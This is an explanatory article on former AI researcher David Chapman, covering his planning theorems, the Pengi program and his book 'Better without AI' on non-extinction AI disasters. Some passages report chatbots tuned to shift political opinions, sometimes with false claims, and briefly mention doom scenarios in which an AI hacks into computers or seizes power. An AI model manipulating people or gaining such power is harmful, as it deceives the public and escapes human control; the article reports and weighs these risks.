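# David Chapman's "Better without AI" and his break with AI research

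## Who is David Chapman, and why did he leave AI research?

David Chapman is a former artificial intelligence researcher who published *Better without AI* in 2023, free on the web and in paperback. In it, he argues that present-day AI can cause disasters short of human extinction, that nobody has described a specific path to a good outcome, and that people should resist AI until somebody does. Chapman earned his doctorate in AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and worked there through the 1980s, as the field's main research programme was heading for failure.

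That programme is now called good old-fashioned AI, or GOFAI. From the 1950s to the 1980s, its researchers tried to produce intelligence by having computers reason over explicit symbols. A program stored a fact such as "block a is on block b" as an expression in a database, then used rules to derive further expressions from it. Neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, are programs whose behaviour comes from many numerical settings adjusted automatically using examples.

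In GOFAI's theory of action, an agent plans before it acts, using logic to work out a full sequence of actions that will reach its goal. Researchers tested their planners on toy blocks. Suppose block c sits on block a, block b stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with a on b and b on c. The agent can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. If the planner starts by putting b on c, a is stuck under both. If it starts by clearing a and putting it on b, it can no longer move b onto c. The solution is to interleave the two tasks by moving c to the table, then b onto c, then a onto b. In 1973, a well-known program by Gerald Sussman could do this only with what Sussman called a "hack".

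### What Chapman proved about planning

As a master's student, Chapman wanted a planner only as a component of a larger problem-solver. He tried to copy the one he had heard was the best, and after three botched attempts he had "a planner that worked, but no idea why". He replaced it with TWEAK, a program simple enough to prove theorems about, which he presented in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (Chapman, 1985), an MIT report that became a journal article in 1987.

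Each step in a TWEAK plan has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. While building a plan, TWEAK fixes the order of steps only when it has to, so an unfinished plan represents every complete ordering that fits it. Checking these orderings one at a time is impractical because their number grows so quickly. Three steps with no fixed order can run in 6 ways, and ten steps can run in 3,628,800.

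Chapman got around this with a test he called the modal truth criterion. A fact is sure to hold at a given point in the plan if something earlier establishes it and no step that might come in between could undo it without another step restoring it. The time this test takes grows only as a fixed power of the number of steps. Chapman used it to prove that any plan TWEAK returns will work, and that TWEAK will find a plan if one exists.

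The same report contains three theorems about limits, each with its own assumptions. One is that planning is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine, for every planning problem, whether a plan exists. Chapman showed how to write any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) as a TWEAK problem that has a solution exactly when the machine eventually halts, and no general procedure can decide whether a machine halts. The proof requires an infinite starting situation to represent the machine's endless tape, and Chapman warned that the theorem "is weaker than it may appear". Another theorem requires only a finite starting situation but relies on richer actions, whose effects depend on the situation in which the agent performs them.

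The remaining theorem matters most for what followed. TWEAK is fast because it allows only crude actions, whose effects must all be fixed and listed in advance. Chapman thought this made the program "almost useless as a real-world planner". In his example, block d has room for two other blocks, and a plan puts a, b and c on it in any order. Neither b nor c fills d alone, so checking the other steps one at a time reveals no problem for a. But in two of the six possible orders, b and c both go first, leaving no room for a. To catch this, a planner has to examine either all the orders or all the combinations of other steps, and twenty steps form more than a million combinations.

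Chapman proved that deciding whether a fact is sure to hold in a partly ordered plan is NP-hard once actions can be conditional, or can have effects that depend on the situation or follow indirectly. This means the problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, so such a method is unlikely to exist here. The proof turns a logical formula into a plan, so that different orderings of the steps correspond to different combinations of true and false.

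Chapman's theorems concern worst cases and apply to planners that must be both fully general and always correct. They are narrower than Bram (2016) suggested in *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can't Dance*, an interview that introduced Chapman as having shown that no feasible, general method could let an AI plan for all contingencies. Chapman himself listed three ways out: hope that practical cases are easier, accept plans that sometimes fail, or give up generality and supply a special test for each domain. In every domain he examined, an efficient special test was easy to find. He doubted that practical cases would turn out easy, but he called that an empirical matter. The planning researcher Nau, who described the paper as widely acknowledged to be a major step, also wrote of "much confusion about the meaning of his results". The part of the criterion about what is merely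 possible later proved wrong, but the part TWEAK depends on stands.

By the end of the report, Chapman had begun to wonder whether people plan this way at all, a question no theorem could settle. He suspected that they improvise, doing something easy and fixing it when it fails.

### Breakfast as evidence

In *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989), Chapman dates the break to 1985, when he and several other researchers independently concluded that activity does not require plans. His main collaborator from then on was Phil Agre, another doctoral student at the MIT laboratory.

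They were partly inspired by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued more than a decade earlier in *What Computers Can't Do* that AI would run into this kind of trouble. Dreyfus drew on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who had analysed the skills of ordinary practical life. Chapman summed up Heidegger for Bram by saying that most of life is "like breakfast, and very unlike chess". On this view, formal reasoning depends on embodied, everyday competence, and cognitive science had this backwards.

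Agre and Chapman borrowed a method from ethnomethodology, a discipline that analyses recordings of people talking and working moment by moment, and watched themselves make breakfast. In *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain*, Chapman told the podcaster Marick about his favourite finding, which involves the mismatched bowls in a graduate-student kitchen. You take a decent bowl from near the top of the stack, eat from it, wash it and put it back on top. After a while the good bowls are all near the top, though nobody set out to sort them or keeps track of their order. If a party scrambles the stack, it gets sorted again in the same way.

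Agre called such a pattern a routine. On their account, a routine continues mostly because of affordances, which are things a person perceives in a situation that show a possible action and its effect. Chapman argued that the brain is too slow to prove theorems about what to do next in the fraction of a second people take to react to events. A stack of bowls shows that order can arise without a plan, but not that most order does. Agre treated the generalisation as a research question, and he and Chapman wrote a program to test it.

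### Pengi

The program, Pengi, played a video game called Pengo, which Chapman had rebuilt from memory. The player steers a penguin around a grid of ice blocks while bees hunt it. A bee kills the penguin by getting next to it, and both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks, which slide and crush whatever they hit. The bees move fast and partly at random, so long plans soon go out of date. In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) presented the result as "complex, apparently planful activity" from a program that had no explicit model of the world.

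Pengi has a visual system and a central system. The simulated visual system, based on experiments on human attention, looks for useful configurations on the board and places markers on a handful of objects. It moves each marker along with its object and measures the distances between them. The central system, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates with no memory, chooses the action. At every tick of the game's clock, it takes in yes-or-no values from the visual system and outputs a direction to move in and a signal to kick or not. Only the markers carry information from one tick to the next. Chapman told Marick that the simplicity was deliberate, because AI at the time rewarded "baroque software architectures" and he and Agre wanted to see how much the stupidest possible design could do.

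The markers rely on what Agre and Chapman called deictic representation, which picks things out by their present relation to the agent and its purpose. A GOFAI program would record which squares block 12 and block 217 are in, then keep track of both blocks. Pengi instead represents "the block I am about to kick", which may be a different block a second later. It also doesn't matter which bee is which, only what each one's position means for the penguin.

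When the penguin, a block and a bee stand in a line with the block in the middle, the visual system marks that bee as the enemy bee. It then compares how far the penguin and the bee are from the block. They move at the same speed, so whichever is nearer will reach the block first. If the penguin is nearer, the gates send it running at the block to kick it into the bee. If the bee is nearer, it is about to kick the block at the penguin, so the gates send the penguin out of the way. One tick later, the whole computation runs again on fresh measurements. If the bee has wandered off by then, the signal to run for the block stops, and the system has no failed plan to repair because it never made one.

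Longer manoeuvres work the same way. Pengi can kick a block so that it stops in line with a bee, chase after it and kick it again. Each configuration of the board triggers its own action, and the first action tends to produce the configuration that triggers the next, so the sequence looks like a three-step plan to anyone watching.

Chapman described the game-playing program he wrote with Agre as "superhumanly good in some ways, and terrible in others." It could track more moving objects than people can, which he considered unrealistic, but it was still much worse than a reasonably competent human player. They had coded only a small number of affordances and meant to add more, but they dropped the project because Agre had a dissertation to finish and Chapman wanted to take the research in a slightly different direction.

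In 1989 Matthew Ginsberg criticized the approach, arguing that a program which stores the right action for every possible situation must grow exponentially with the number of its sensors. He counted Pengi as an approximate example of such a program. Chapman replied that this is true of arbitrary tasks but not of real ones, which have structure that a designer can exploit. He added that Pengi's markers gave it some memory. He supported his reply with Blockhead, a program he wrote in a day. Using 152 logic gates, it copied a stack of labelled blocks in a world of 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10<sup>56</sup> ways. Blockhead never represented the arrangement, and to dig out a block it moved whatever was on top to the table without registering what that was.

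The reply deals with Ginsberg's counting argument, but a stack of blocks is an easy case, and Chapman called both the program and its problem trivial. He thought there were better objections to Pengi: it was specific to one game, did not improve with practice and could not recognize some kinds of novelty. He also accepted that many tasks do need plans, and suggested that people use a plan loosely, as a guide when the right move is unclear. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, set out to refute a stronger position, that planning and representation are irrelevant to everyday activity. (Herbert Simon had co-written the 1959 program from which the later planners descend.) Masis (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, objected instead that Heidegger's account of human existence cannot become a program without turning into a description of mechanisms. This objection is stronger against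 Pengi as a rendering of Heidegger than as a way to play a video game.

### Robots that dance, and the exit

Chapman's doctoral thesis, *Vision, Instruction, and Action* (1990), followed up the idea of using plans loosely. It describes Sonja, a program that plays a dungeon game and takes advice from a human. When told to go in and get the amulet, Sonja has to do three things that aren't in the instruction: work out which of three amulets the adviser means, find the doorway of the right room, and kill the ghost blocking it.

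But somebody had to program such systems by hand, which looked infeasible for anything much harder than a video game. A system would have to learn its own skills. Around 1990 Chapman wrote *Robots That Dance*, an informal proposal for how one might do so, which circulated widely electronically though he never formally published it. He wanted to build a robot that could dance to rock and roll with a partner. Dancing has no goal and no correct solution, and people learn it by doing it with someone better. He believed that this kind of apprenticeship was the most important form of learning. The robot would watch a partner's move, try it, get it wrong, feel the result through a light and flexible body, and get a little closer the next time. It would also have to seem human enough for people to enjoy dancing with it, since otherwise nobody would teach it. He guessed that the project would take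 five to ten years and estimated his own attention span at about one year.

Chapman did not pursue the proposal. He and Agre had been working towards a computational theory of apprenticeship, but he told Bram that shortly after the proposal they realised that turning their ideas into working programs "was not yet feasible", partly because they lacked computing power. He gave a somewhat different account in a 2016 preface, where he wrote that most of the proposal had gone untried because it was so unlike the mainstream, not because it was too difficult, although he also called it "probably premature".

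Mainstream AI was doing no better. GOFAI collapsed around 1990, and in his 2018 essay *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, Chapman bluntly explains that nearly all of it was false. The old programme seemed to have failed for reasons of principle, and the alternative he had helped build had no next step that anyone could carry out. He thought human-level AI might be possible in principle but saw little hope in any of the approaches then available. His judgement was about feasibility, not danger. His thesis is dated April 1990, and he places the dancing proposal "just before I left the field", which puts his departure at about 1990 or soon after. In the 2018 essay he still wondered whether he and his colleagues should have taken the work further.

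Chapman recounts in *Meaningness* that he went on to found, run and sell a biotechnology informatics company. Since then he has written mostly book-length websites, including *Meaningness*, on problems of meaning and purpose, and *In the Cells of the Eggplant*, on meta-rationality, his term for skill in judging when and how to apply formal reasoning to a particular situation.

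## What dangers does the book describe, and what does it ask people to do?

Chapman published *Better without AI* on the web in early 2023 and as a 216-page paperback on 29 December. After an introduction, its five chapters discuss which kind of AI people should fear, the disasters that present systems could cause, what people can do about them, how to speed up science without dangerous AI, and what sort of future people would like. A technical companion, *Gradient Dissent*, covers the defects of neural networks.

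Chapman places his subject between two existing fields. AI ethics, as he describes it, deals with states and companies that use present AI to classify people unfairly, especially where this repeats old patterns of discrimination. AI safety deals with hypothetical future systems that could kill everyone. He thinks both worries are easy to dismiss, the first as too small and the second as too improbable, but that dismissing either is a mistake. His own subject is what he calls moderate apocalypses, disasters short of extinction that he describes on the book's front page as ranging "up to the scale of our history's worst wars and oppressions". "Moderate" is relative here, since his introduction treats a disaster that kills only a few million people as run-of-the-mill.

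Chapman claims that these middling disasters are more consequential than the ones AI ethics considers and more likely than the ones AI safety considers. He judges them more likely because of the number of leaps that the extreme stories require. He doesn't rely on a forecast, and he calls it futile to ask when an AI catastrophe will happen. In his example of an extreme story, an AI rewrites itself at enormous speed, solves physics in seconds and kills everyone with microscopic machines. Chapman grants that such things are possible in principle, but nobody has any idea how to prevent them, so he turns to disasters that people could do something about.

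### Power without a mind

Chapman calls AI that could cause a catastrophe "Scary AI." He thinks the usual picture of it, a mind that wakes up, forms ambitions and becomes a tyrant, is misleading. Fluidity, a podcast on which Matt Arnold reads the book aloud with Chapman's permission, publishes short summaries of Chapman's reasons.

Chapman argues that nobody can explain what special mental feature, such as self-awareness, intelligence is supposed to require, or what the feature would do. He prefers to treat such features as depending on the observer. He says much the same of agency, the capacity to act on goals of one's own. An AI could cause the same disaster without "real" goals, so he rejects the argument some people make that there is no AI risk because machines can't have them. The chapter links to a video of white blood cells that look as if they have agency. Pengi, Chapman's game-playing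 program, had looked like a planner in much the same way.

Looking out for a human-like mind also leads people to overlook systems that do the same harm in an inhuman way. According to the summary, "superintelligence should scare us only insofar as it grants superpowers", by which Chapman means large new pools of power that nobody keeps in check. Such a pool is dangerous whether a machine or a malicious person uses it. He therefore advises people to list the plausible powers and guard against the specific harm each could do, which they can start doing without a theory of machine minds.

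Chapman's approach protects only against the dangers people can foresee, and he doesn't claim that it does more. A very capable system might find a power that nobody had thought to list, which is what people who fear superintelligence expect.

### From attention to collapse

Chapman argues that AI poses apocalyptic risks even if nobody develops it further. His main example is recommender AI, the systems that choose which posts, videos, products or advertisements each person sees. He collectively calls the giant companies that run them "Mooglebook".

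The scenario starts with advertising. Mooglebook earns more the longer people look at its pages, so it tunes its systems to hold attention. A recommender shows people more of whatever they respond to, which requires no understanding of politics. People then begin, in effect, to work for it. Those who post learn what draws an audience and supply more of it, and some carry their online fights into politics. If hostility to the other side holds attention, hostility spreads, and new viral ideologies form that nobody designed. Institutions whose members are fighting each other stop doing their jobs. In the worst case, Chapman sees societies breaking down on the scale of the dictatorships, genocides and world wars of the twentieth century.

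Nobody in this chain has to intend the outcome, so it is a good example of Scary AI without a mind. Chapman thinks the decay of critical institutions is well under way, and that it may be too late to shut down the systems responsible. He also mentions Scott Alexander's short story "Sort by Controversial", about a program that learns to write statements so divisive that they tear groups apart.

Researchers have since tested some of the links. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues altered the feeds of American users of X (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2024). Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before it reached the screen. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of partisan hostility or contempt for democratic norms, and flagged any post that showed at least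 four. The extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others, while control groups saw their feeds in the usual order. The study consisted of three days of baseline measurement and a week of altered feeds, and 1,256 people completed it.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers equate each shift with three years or more of the recent change in American partisan feeling. The estimates are rough, though, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warmer group. Participants also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling through the more hostile feed, but this had faded by the final survey. That survey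 took place the day after the experiment, so it can't show whether the change in feeling towards the other party lasted.

This is decent evidence that what a feed shows people can change how they feel about their opponents. It is weaker evidence for the earlier step in Chapman's scenario, in which chasing attention leads to spreading hostility. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but the flagged ones drew no more than milder political posts, and hiding them made no measurable difference to how much people used X. If that holds generally, Mooglebook could reduce the hostility without losing much usage, and the scenario would be easier to prevent than Chapman suggests. The content of the posts may also matter more than whether an algorithm ranks them. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election, found no evidence that a simple chronological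 feed or a change in exposure to like-minded sources affected polarisation.

Unlike the AI in the recommender scenario, chatbots argue with people directly. Chapman predicts in his introduction that once-respected sources of information will publish "mysteriously persuasive nonsense". Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how persuasive chatbots are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations averaged nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

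Among models tested as their developers released them, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was the most persuasive, moving opinion by 11.76 points. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. The most effective of eight strategies was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could.

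However, the March 2025 model did produce more nonsense when the researchers told it to argue with information. Only 62% of its claims checked out, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehood doesn't seem to have made the arguments more persuasive, because another model became less accurate but no more convincing when the researchers told it to make things up. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims.

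Hackenburg and colleagues also tuned a chatbot roughly the way Mooglebook tunes a feed. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as a version of GPT-4o that is far larger and more expensive to run. So a developer doesn't have to be a giant company to make a chatbot more persuasive this way.

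These participants were paid to take a survey, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through long, dense political arguments with a machine. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares seven newer models with real campaign advertisements in two survey experiments, which most earlier work did not do.

No experiment of this kind can test the last steps, in which hostility makes institutions fail and their failure leads to collapse. The nearest thing to evidence is historical. Amnesty International documented that Facebook's systems sometimes promoted hateful messages during the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar, when more than 700,000 people fled the country. The case shows that a recommender made an atrocity worse, but soldiers carried out the killing, in a country with a long history of persecuting the Rohingya.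 It doesn't show that a recommender can cause the collapse of a society that would otherwise have survived.

It is also unclear how many people live the way the scenario assumes. In a comment on chavenet's *Moderate apocalypses* (2025), a post about the book on the discussion site MetaFilter, klangklangston wrote that it "relies on an overly-online view of human behavior" and underestimates how adaptable people are. The X experiment gives this some support. Piccardi and colleagues turned away about a quarter of the users they screened because politics made up less than 5% of their feeds, and half of the participants had X open for less than 20 minutes a day. Institutions can still suffer even if only politicians, journalists and activists are caught up in the fight, but that is a narrower claim and would need evidence about those groups.

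### The argument for shutting AI down

The scenarios feed into a more general argument, which Chapman set out in the introduction to the early web version. It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems are powerful, and nobody knows how they work, what they can do or what their wider effects will be.
2. People have worked out a few dozen reasonably detailed and plausible scenarios in which AI leads to disaster.
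3. Nobody has worked out one that leads to a good outcome.
4. So people should shut AI down, unless they can find a specific beneficial path and gain some confidence in taking it.

The paperback's blurb is milder than the early introduction, in which AI "will crush our ability to make sense of the world". The blurb has "may" instead of "will". It also replaces the demand to shut AI down with the question of whether people can have the benefits of new technology without succumbing to the risks. The demand still appears in the book, among Chapman's recommended actions.

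Chapman's argument is weak if it rests on the number of bad scenarios, because he attributes the scenarios to people concerned about future risks, and their concern partly explains why so many are bad. The argument works better as a claim about the burden of proof: if a technology could cause a disaster on the scale of a world war, the people who want to build it should first explain how it will turn out well.

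That is still an unusual standard. Nobody had mapped a specific path to a good outcome before cities installed electricity. The standard also seems to conflict with Chapman's earlier view that people mostly improvise. Improvising works for making breakfast because mistakes are small and the cook can fix them. The two positions are compatible only if mistakes with AI are too large or too hard to reverse for people to correct as they go. Chapman suggests it may already be too late to shut down recommender AI. If so, some mistakes with AI are that hard to reverse, but the shutdown he calls for would also be much harder to carry out.

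The conclusion also depends on stopping being possible and less harmful than continuing. One early reader pointed out that each developer has reasons to keep racing, regardless of what would be best for everyone. Chapman warns in the introduction that people who revolt against the machines may destroy systems they need to survive, so a shutdown would have to be orderly. In his chapter on scientific progress, he responds to the worry about lost benefits by arguing that such progress may not require AI.

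The same reader denied the third premise, saying that scenarios with good outcomes do exist. In support, the reader cited the poor record of predictions of catastrophe and a hypothesis that AI systems will naturally form many of the same concepts as people, which would make it easier to give them human aims. Both are reasons for hope, and the second is at least the start of a route, but neither is the specific, worked-out one that Chapman asks for, so the reply does not refute his premise. It is a stronger objection to the idea that people need such a route before they go on.

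### The seven actions

Chapman recommends seven kinds of action. Between them they call on the general public, computer professionals, AI ethics and safety organisations, funders and governments.

Chapman calls for an end to digital surveillance. Companies track people online and store what they learn in databases, which he considers a main resource for harmful AI. Without these databases, recommender systems would have far less data on what holds each person's attention. He thinks both technical and political approaches are feasible. Individuals can install software that blocks advertisements and trackers, which the FBI also recommends as protection against criminals. They can also join the privacy campaigns of groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Governments can legislate and sue. Fluidity's list of the chapter's links includes the US Federal Trade Commission's case against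 Kochava, a data broker, for selling data that tracks people at reproductive health clinics and places of worship.

This action fits the recommender scenario better than it fits chatbots. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about the person they were talking to, persuasion rose by only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. The models had each person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and with some methods they also had nine demographic and political details. That is much less information than years of browsing history, so the result doesn't show how much a Mooglebook database could add.

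**Develop and mandate intrinsic cybersecurity.** In many stories of AI doom, the machine gains its power by breaking into other computers. Chapman argues that this is easy now because nearly all systems are insecure, and that they are insecure because hardly anyone has a serious incentive to protect them. Computer professionals would have to build security in from the start, and governments would have to require it. Of the seven, this proposal most clearly applies his advice to fear power and not minds. It takes away a specific power, works equally well against human intruders, and can win support from people who think the rest of the book is wrong.

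Chapman asks people to mistrust machine learning because it is dangerous to rely on systems that fail unpredictably. He considers the unreliability of current AI inherent and impossible to fix. He wants people to avoid the technology where they can, governments to regulate it, and engineers to replace it with something better.

**Fight DOOM AI with SCIENCE! and ENGINEERING!!** is a joking title for a serious proposal, aimed mainly at researchers and their funders. Chapman says they should investigate how current systems produce their results, so that people understand the specific risks and can build safer technology. *Gradient Dissent* develops the idea at length.

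Chapman's call to **spurn artificial ideology** is his direct answer to the recommender scenario, and everyone can take part. He asks people to notice when their political convictions come from a feed, and to stop acting on them. Organisations have a role too. The chapter links to a statement by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that it would keep to its business mission and stay out of unrelated political causes. If feeds damage institutions by setting their members against each other, a rule like this protects them where the damage happens. Klangklangston thought the advice would appeal to "a certain type of nerd" who likes to feel above politics. Chapman does not claim to be above it, and near the end of the book he writes that no realistic approach to AI can avoid questions of power and social organisation.

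**Recognize that AI is probably net harmful.** In the introduction, Chapman calls for shutting AI down because nobody can describe a good path. He repeats the call here on the grounds that present and near-future systems already do more harm than good, whatever their longer-term risks. He is arguing against people who hope to make those systems safe while they keep running. The word "probably" matters because a claim about net harm requires weighing the benefits too, and the studies of feeds and chatbots measured only particular harms.

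The book asks people to create a negative public image for AI, which anyone can help do by criticising it in public. In 2023 Chapman wrote that most of the money for AI research came from the advertising industry, which may fund it mainly to look good and offset the obvious harm the industry does. If AI became an embarrassment, that motive would disappear. The plan depends on his guess about motives, and it would work less well against a company that makes its money by selling AI. Bad publicity can also backfire. Another commenter under chavenet's post warned of "criti-hype", criticism that makes AI sound so powerful that it helps developers raise money.

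## Why does Chapman expect harm and little benefit from neural networks, and how has that held up?

Chapman's distrust of machine learning, which underlies several of his recommended actions, is older than the book. He set out much of it in 2018 in *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, an essay mainly for people working in the field. He took the essay's framework from his 1990 thesis, and writes that his main change of mind since then was to put more weight on whether results are true.

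### Six standards and a dishwasher

In the essay, Chapman argues that AI borrows its standards from six fields: science, engineering, mathematics, philosophy, design and spectacle. These standards conflict, so a result can meet one standard and be worthless by another. A proof that an algorithm will eventually reach the right answer may be good mathematics. But if the algorithm would still be far from the answer after a trillion years on 10<sup>100</sup> processors, the proof has no value as AI, which is about machines people might realistically build. A company whose advertisements get 0.73% more clicks seems to have done engineering, but if nobody knows why the number rose, it might fall again tomorrow.

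Chapman was most worried about the science. A typical paper, he said, reports that researchers applied some kind of program to some kind of task and got a certain percentage of the answers right. He compared this to announcing that today's squid is bigger than the last one, which may be true but doesn't test any general theory. To find out why a program scores well, researchers would have to run many variants of it on many variants of the task, and then try quite different programs and tasks. Chapman granted that many researchers do some of this, but he thought the field as a whole leaves gaps because of its culture of competing for scores. He found this especially wasteful because AI researchers, unlike almost all other scientists, can repeat an experiment exactly under perfectly controlled conditions.

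He saw the same habits in social psychology before its replication crisis, when psychologists discovered that many of their published findings were false. The habits included leaving out controls, not reporting failures and interpreting results after the fact, so Chapman expected many AI results to be false too. The essay gives little evidence of that because he left his examples for later posts. But a week after he published it, the machine learning researchers Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt posted *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, which by Chapman's account makes similar arguments with many detailed examples.

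The standard he takes from design applies to problems that nobody can state exactly, such as what makes a good translation. Researchers tend to replace such a problem with a mathematical one and keep the old name. "Learning", for instance, becomes function approximation, finding a formula that fits a set of examples. The mathematical problem can be harder than the real one, as GOFAI's planning problem was, because it ignored an agent's ability to keep looking at the situation while acting, which Pengi exploited. When the mathematical problem is easier, researchers overestimate their progress. Chapman suggested that a neural network apparently learning to translate Mandarin might only be storing pairs of short phrases in an expensive and unreliable lookup table.

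Spectacle makes this kind of mistake worse. Chapman asks the reader to imagine a 1950s television advertisement for an automatic dishwasher, in which a woman frowns at a pile of dirty plates, then smiles at a clean stack. A viewer who had never heard of a dishwasher might reasonably picture a robot with two arms standing at the sink, and conclude that it could also vacuum the floor and change the baby. The advertisement is accurate, and the machine may get glasses cleaner than a person can. But the dishwasher is a box that sprays hot water, and a person still has to pick up the greasy dishes and load them, which would be the hardest part for a robot.

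Chapman's historical example is SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd that held a conversation in English about a simulated world of toy blocks. Chapman calls the 1970 dialogue perhaps the most spectacular AI demonstration of all time, and thought SHRDLU seemed to understand language better than Siri or Alexa did almost half a century later. It kept researchers confident in GOFAI for another fifteen years. By 1986 Winograd had concluded that the program only seemed to understand, and that he had fooled himself and the field without any dishonesty.

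Chapman includes himself among the people who were fooled by GOFAI's terminology. GOFAI programs built labelled diagrams of connections, and their makers called the diagrams "knowledge" and the operations on them "reasoning", relying on these words when they should have relied on experiments. He thinks neural network researchers do something similar with the word "neural". Their networks descend from a model of the nerve cell that McCulloch and Pitts published in 1943, but later researchers changed it to suit computers, while neuroscientists developed a far more complicated picture of real cells. Backpropagation, the method for working out how each of a network's numerical settings contributed to an error, doesn't seem biologically plausible, although Chapman concedes that nobody can rule it out. He argues that the comparison with brains survives because it suggests that the networks will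 succeed and also excuses the lack of explanations, since brains work even though nobody knows how. In a comic dialogue he wrote, a researcher says that neural networks are like brains because they can perform any computation, and the other speaker replies that a phone can too.

The parallel with GOFAI is a good account of how clever people deceive themselves about why a program works, but it is much weaker as a prediction that the program will fail. GOFAI had bad explanations and also ran into fundamental obstacles, but a technology can keep improving even when the explanations of why it works are equally bad.

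### From curiosity to opposition

Two years before the essay, Chapman had sounded fairly friendly towards deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. He told Bram that it had had "some spectacular recent successes" and was more flexible than GOFAI because its models were statistical instead of strictly logical. He cautioned that it needed enormous quantities of data, whereas people often learn from a single example. He said it would be "fascinating" to discover its scope and limits. He already suspected one limit, having suggested on Twitter in February 2016 that image classifiers were probably cheating by relying on colour and texture.

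In 2018 Chapman wanted to reform AI research through more experiments, more philosophical curiosity, a better understanding of design and more careful demonstrations. He knew some readers would rather hear when superintelligent AI would take their jobs, make everyone rich or kill everyone, and he answered "Who knows?" He guessed that there was much less to deep learning than its demonstrations suggested. He expected the AI research of the time to produce a stream of useful software, just as dishwashers led to more labour-saving appliances but never to a household robot.

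By 2023 he wanted people to shut AI down. In the book's introduction, he argues that AI systems seem "startlingly powerful", and that their power combined with people's ignorance of how they work is dangerous. He made nearly the same complaint about ignorance in his 2018 essay, but the concern about power is new. In the essay, he thought a program that nobody understood would probably disappoint its makers and lose them their funding, while in the book he expects people to rely on it.

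Doubting that AI works is different from fearing AI that works, and evidence for one position can count against the other. If neural networks can do little, the harm comes from people trusting them too much and should shrink as they repeatedly disappoint, but if they can do a great deal and nobody knows how, every success increases the danger. Chapman can consistently hold some of both positions, because a system may be good enough for people to use it everywhere and still fail often enough to hurt them. His objections to recommender AI hardly depend on the doubt, since a recommender does its damage by succeeding at holding attention. However, he also kept the claim from 2018 that there is less to these systems than meets the eye, and that claim gets weaker each time they do something hard.

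### *Gradient Dissent*

Chapman makes his technical case in *Gradient Dissent*. The title is a pun on gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its settings to reduce its errors. In the chapter summaries on the page for Play Podcasts' *Fluidity*, he describes such networks as "extremely expensive, poorly understood, unfixably unreliable, deceptive, data hungry, and inherently limited". He calls the misleading talk that protects them, including the comparison with brains, "backpropaganda". He says researchers arrived at the present systems by varying mechanisms to see what happened, with no theory to guide them, though he accepts that the results can be amazing.

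The chapter on image classifiers follows up Chapman's suspicion from 2016. He concludes that these networks get their power by checking for a vast number of simple, shallow patterns at once. For example, a network might recognise leopards mainly by their spots. It would score well on photographs of leopards, and nobody could tell from the score that it had learned nothing about their shape. But it might mistake a leopard-print sofa for a leopard, a problem described in a 2015 blog post that the chapter links to. The chapter also links to a paper by Geirhos and colleagues, who found that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, rely heavily on texture. This is a good example of how people can misjudge what a network has learned. But Geirhos and colleagues also found that pushing the networks to rely more on shape made them more accurate and more robust.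 That is hard to reconcile with "unfixably", because it means at least some of the fault lay in the training and not in neural networks as such.

The image work also gives Chapman a model of the research he wants. He asks for understanding that is "run-time" (covering what a network does when people use it, not how its settings change during training), "task-relevant" (bearing on the job people want done) and "algorithmic" (identifying the steps from input to output). He thinks researchers have little of this understanding because they have neglected it. They have mostly treated networks as black boxes and studied how training goes. He calls the best of that work scientifically excellent, but considers the hypotheses it tests mainly irrelevant to users and society. For instance, a doctor can't work out from how fast errors fall as a network grows whether a particular network relies on the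 tumour or on the edge of the X-ray.

Engineering would come after the science. Chapman says current AI practice is not engineering, even when it has practical aims, because it has no scientific understanding to build on. Holding the field to engineering norms, he says, could make systems considerably safer. He treats both the science and the engineering as partial remedies. In the long run he wants people to replace neural networks altogether, and he ends the companion with a chapter called "A Better Future, Without Backprop".

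Chapman sketches a possible replacement for text generators such as ChatGPT. He thinks that quite different methods could plausibly cure their unreliability and lower their cost. Much of the research he links to in that chapter concerns programs that look up passages in a large store of documents, so that a network doesn't have to hold all its facts in its own parameters. He then asks whether curing the defects would be good or bad. The question is awkward for him because his book warns about large new pools of power, whereas someone who only doubted AI would welcome a text generator that worked properly. He also worried about multi-step reasoning in text generators. His account of image classifiers doesn't obviously cover such reasoning, because it is hard to see how checking for shallow patterns could carry an argument through many steps that each depend on the last.

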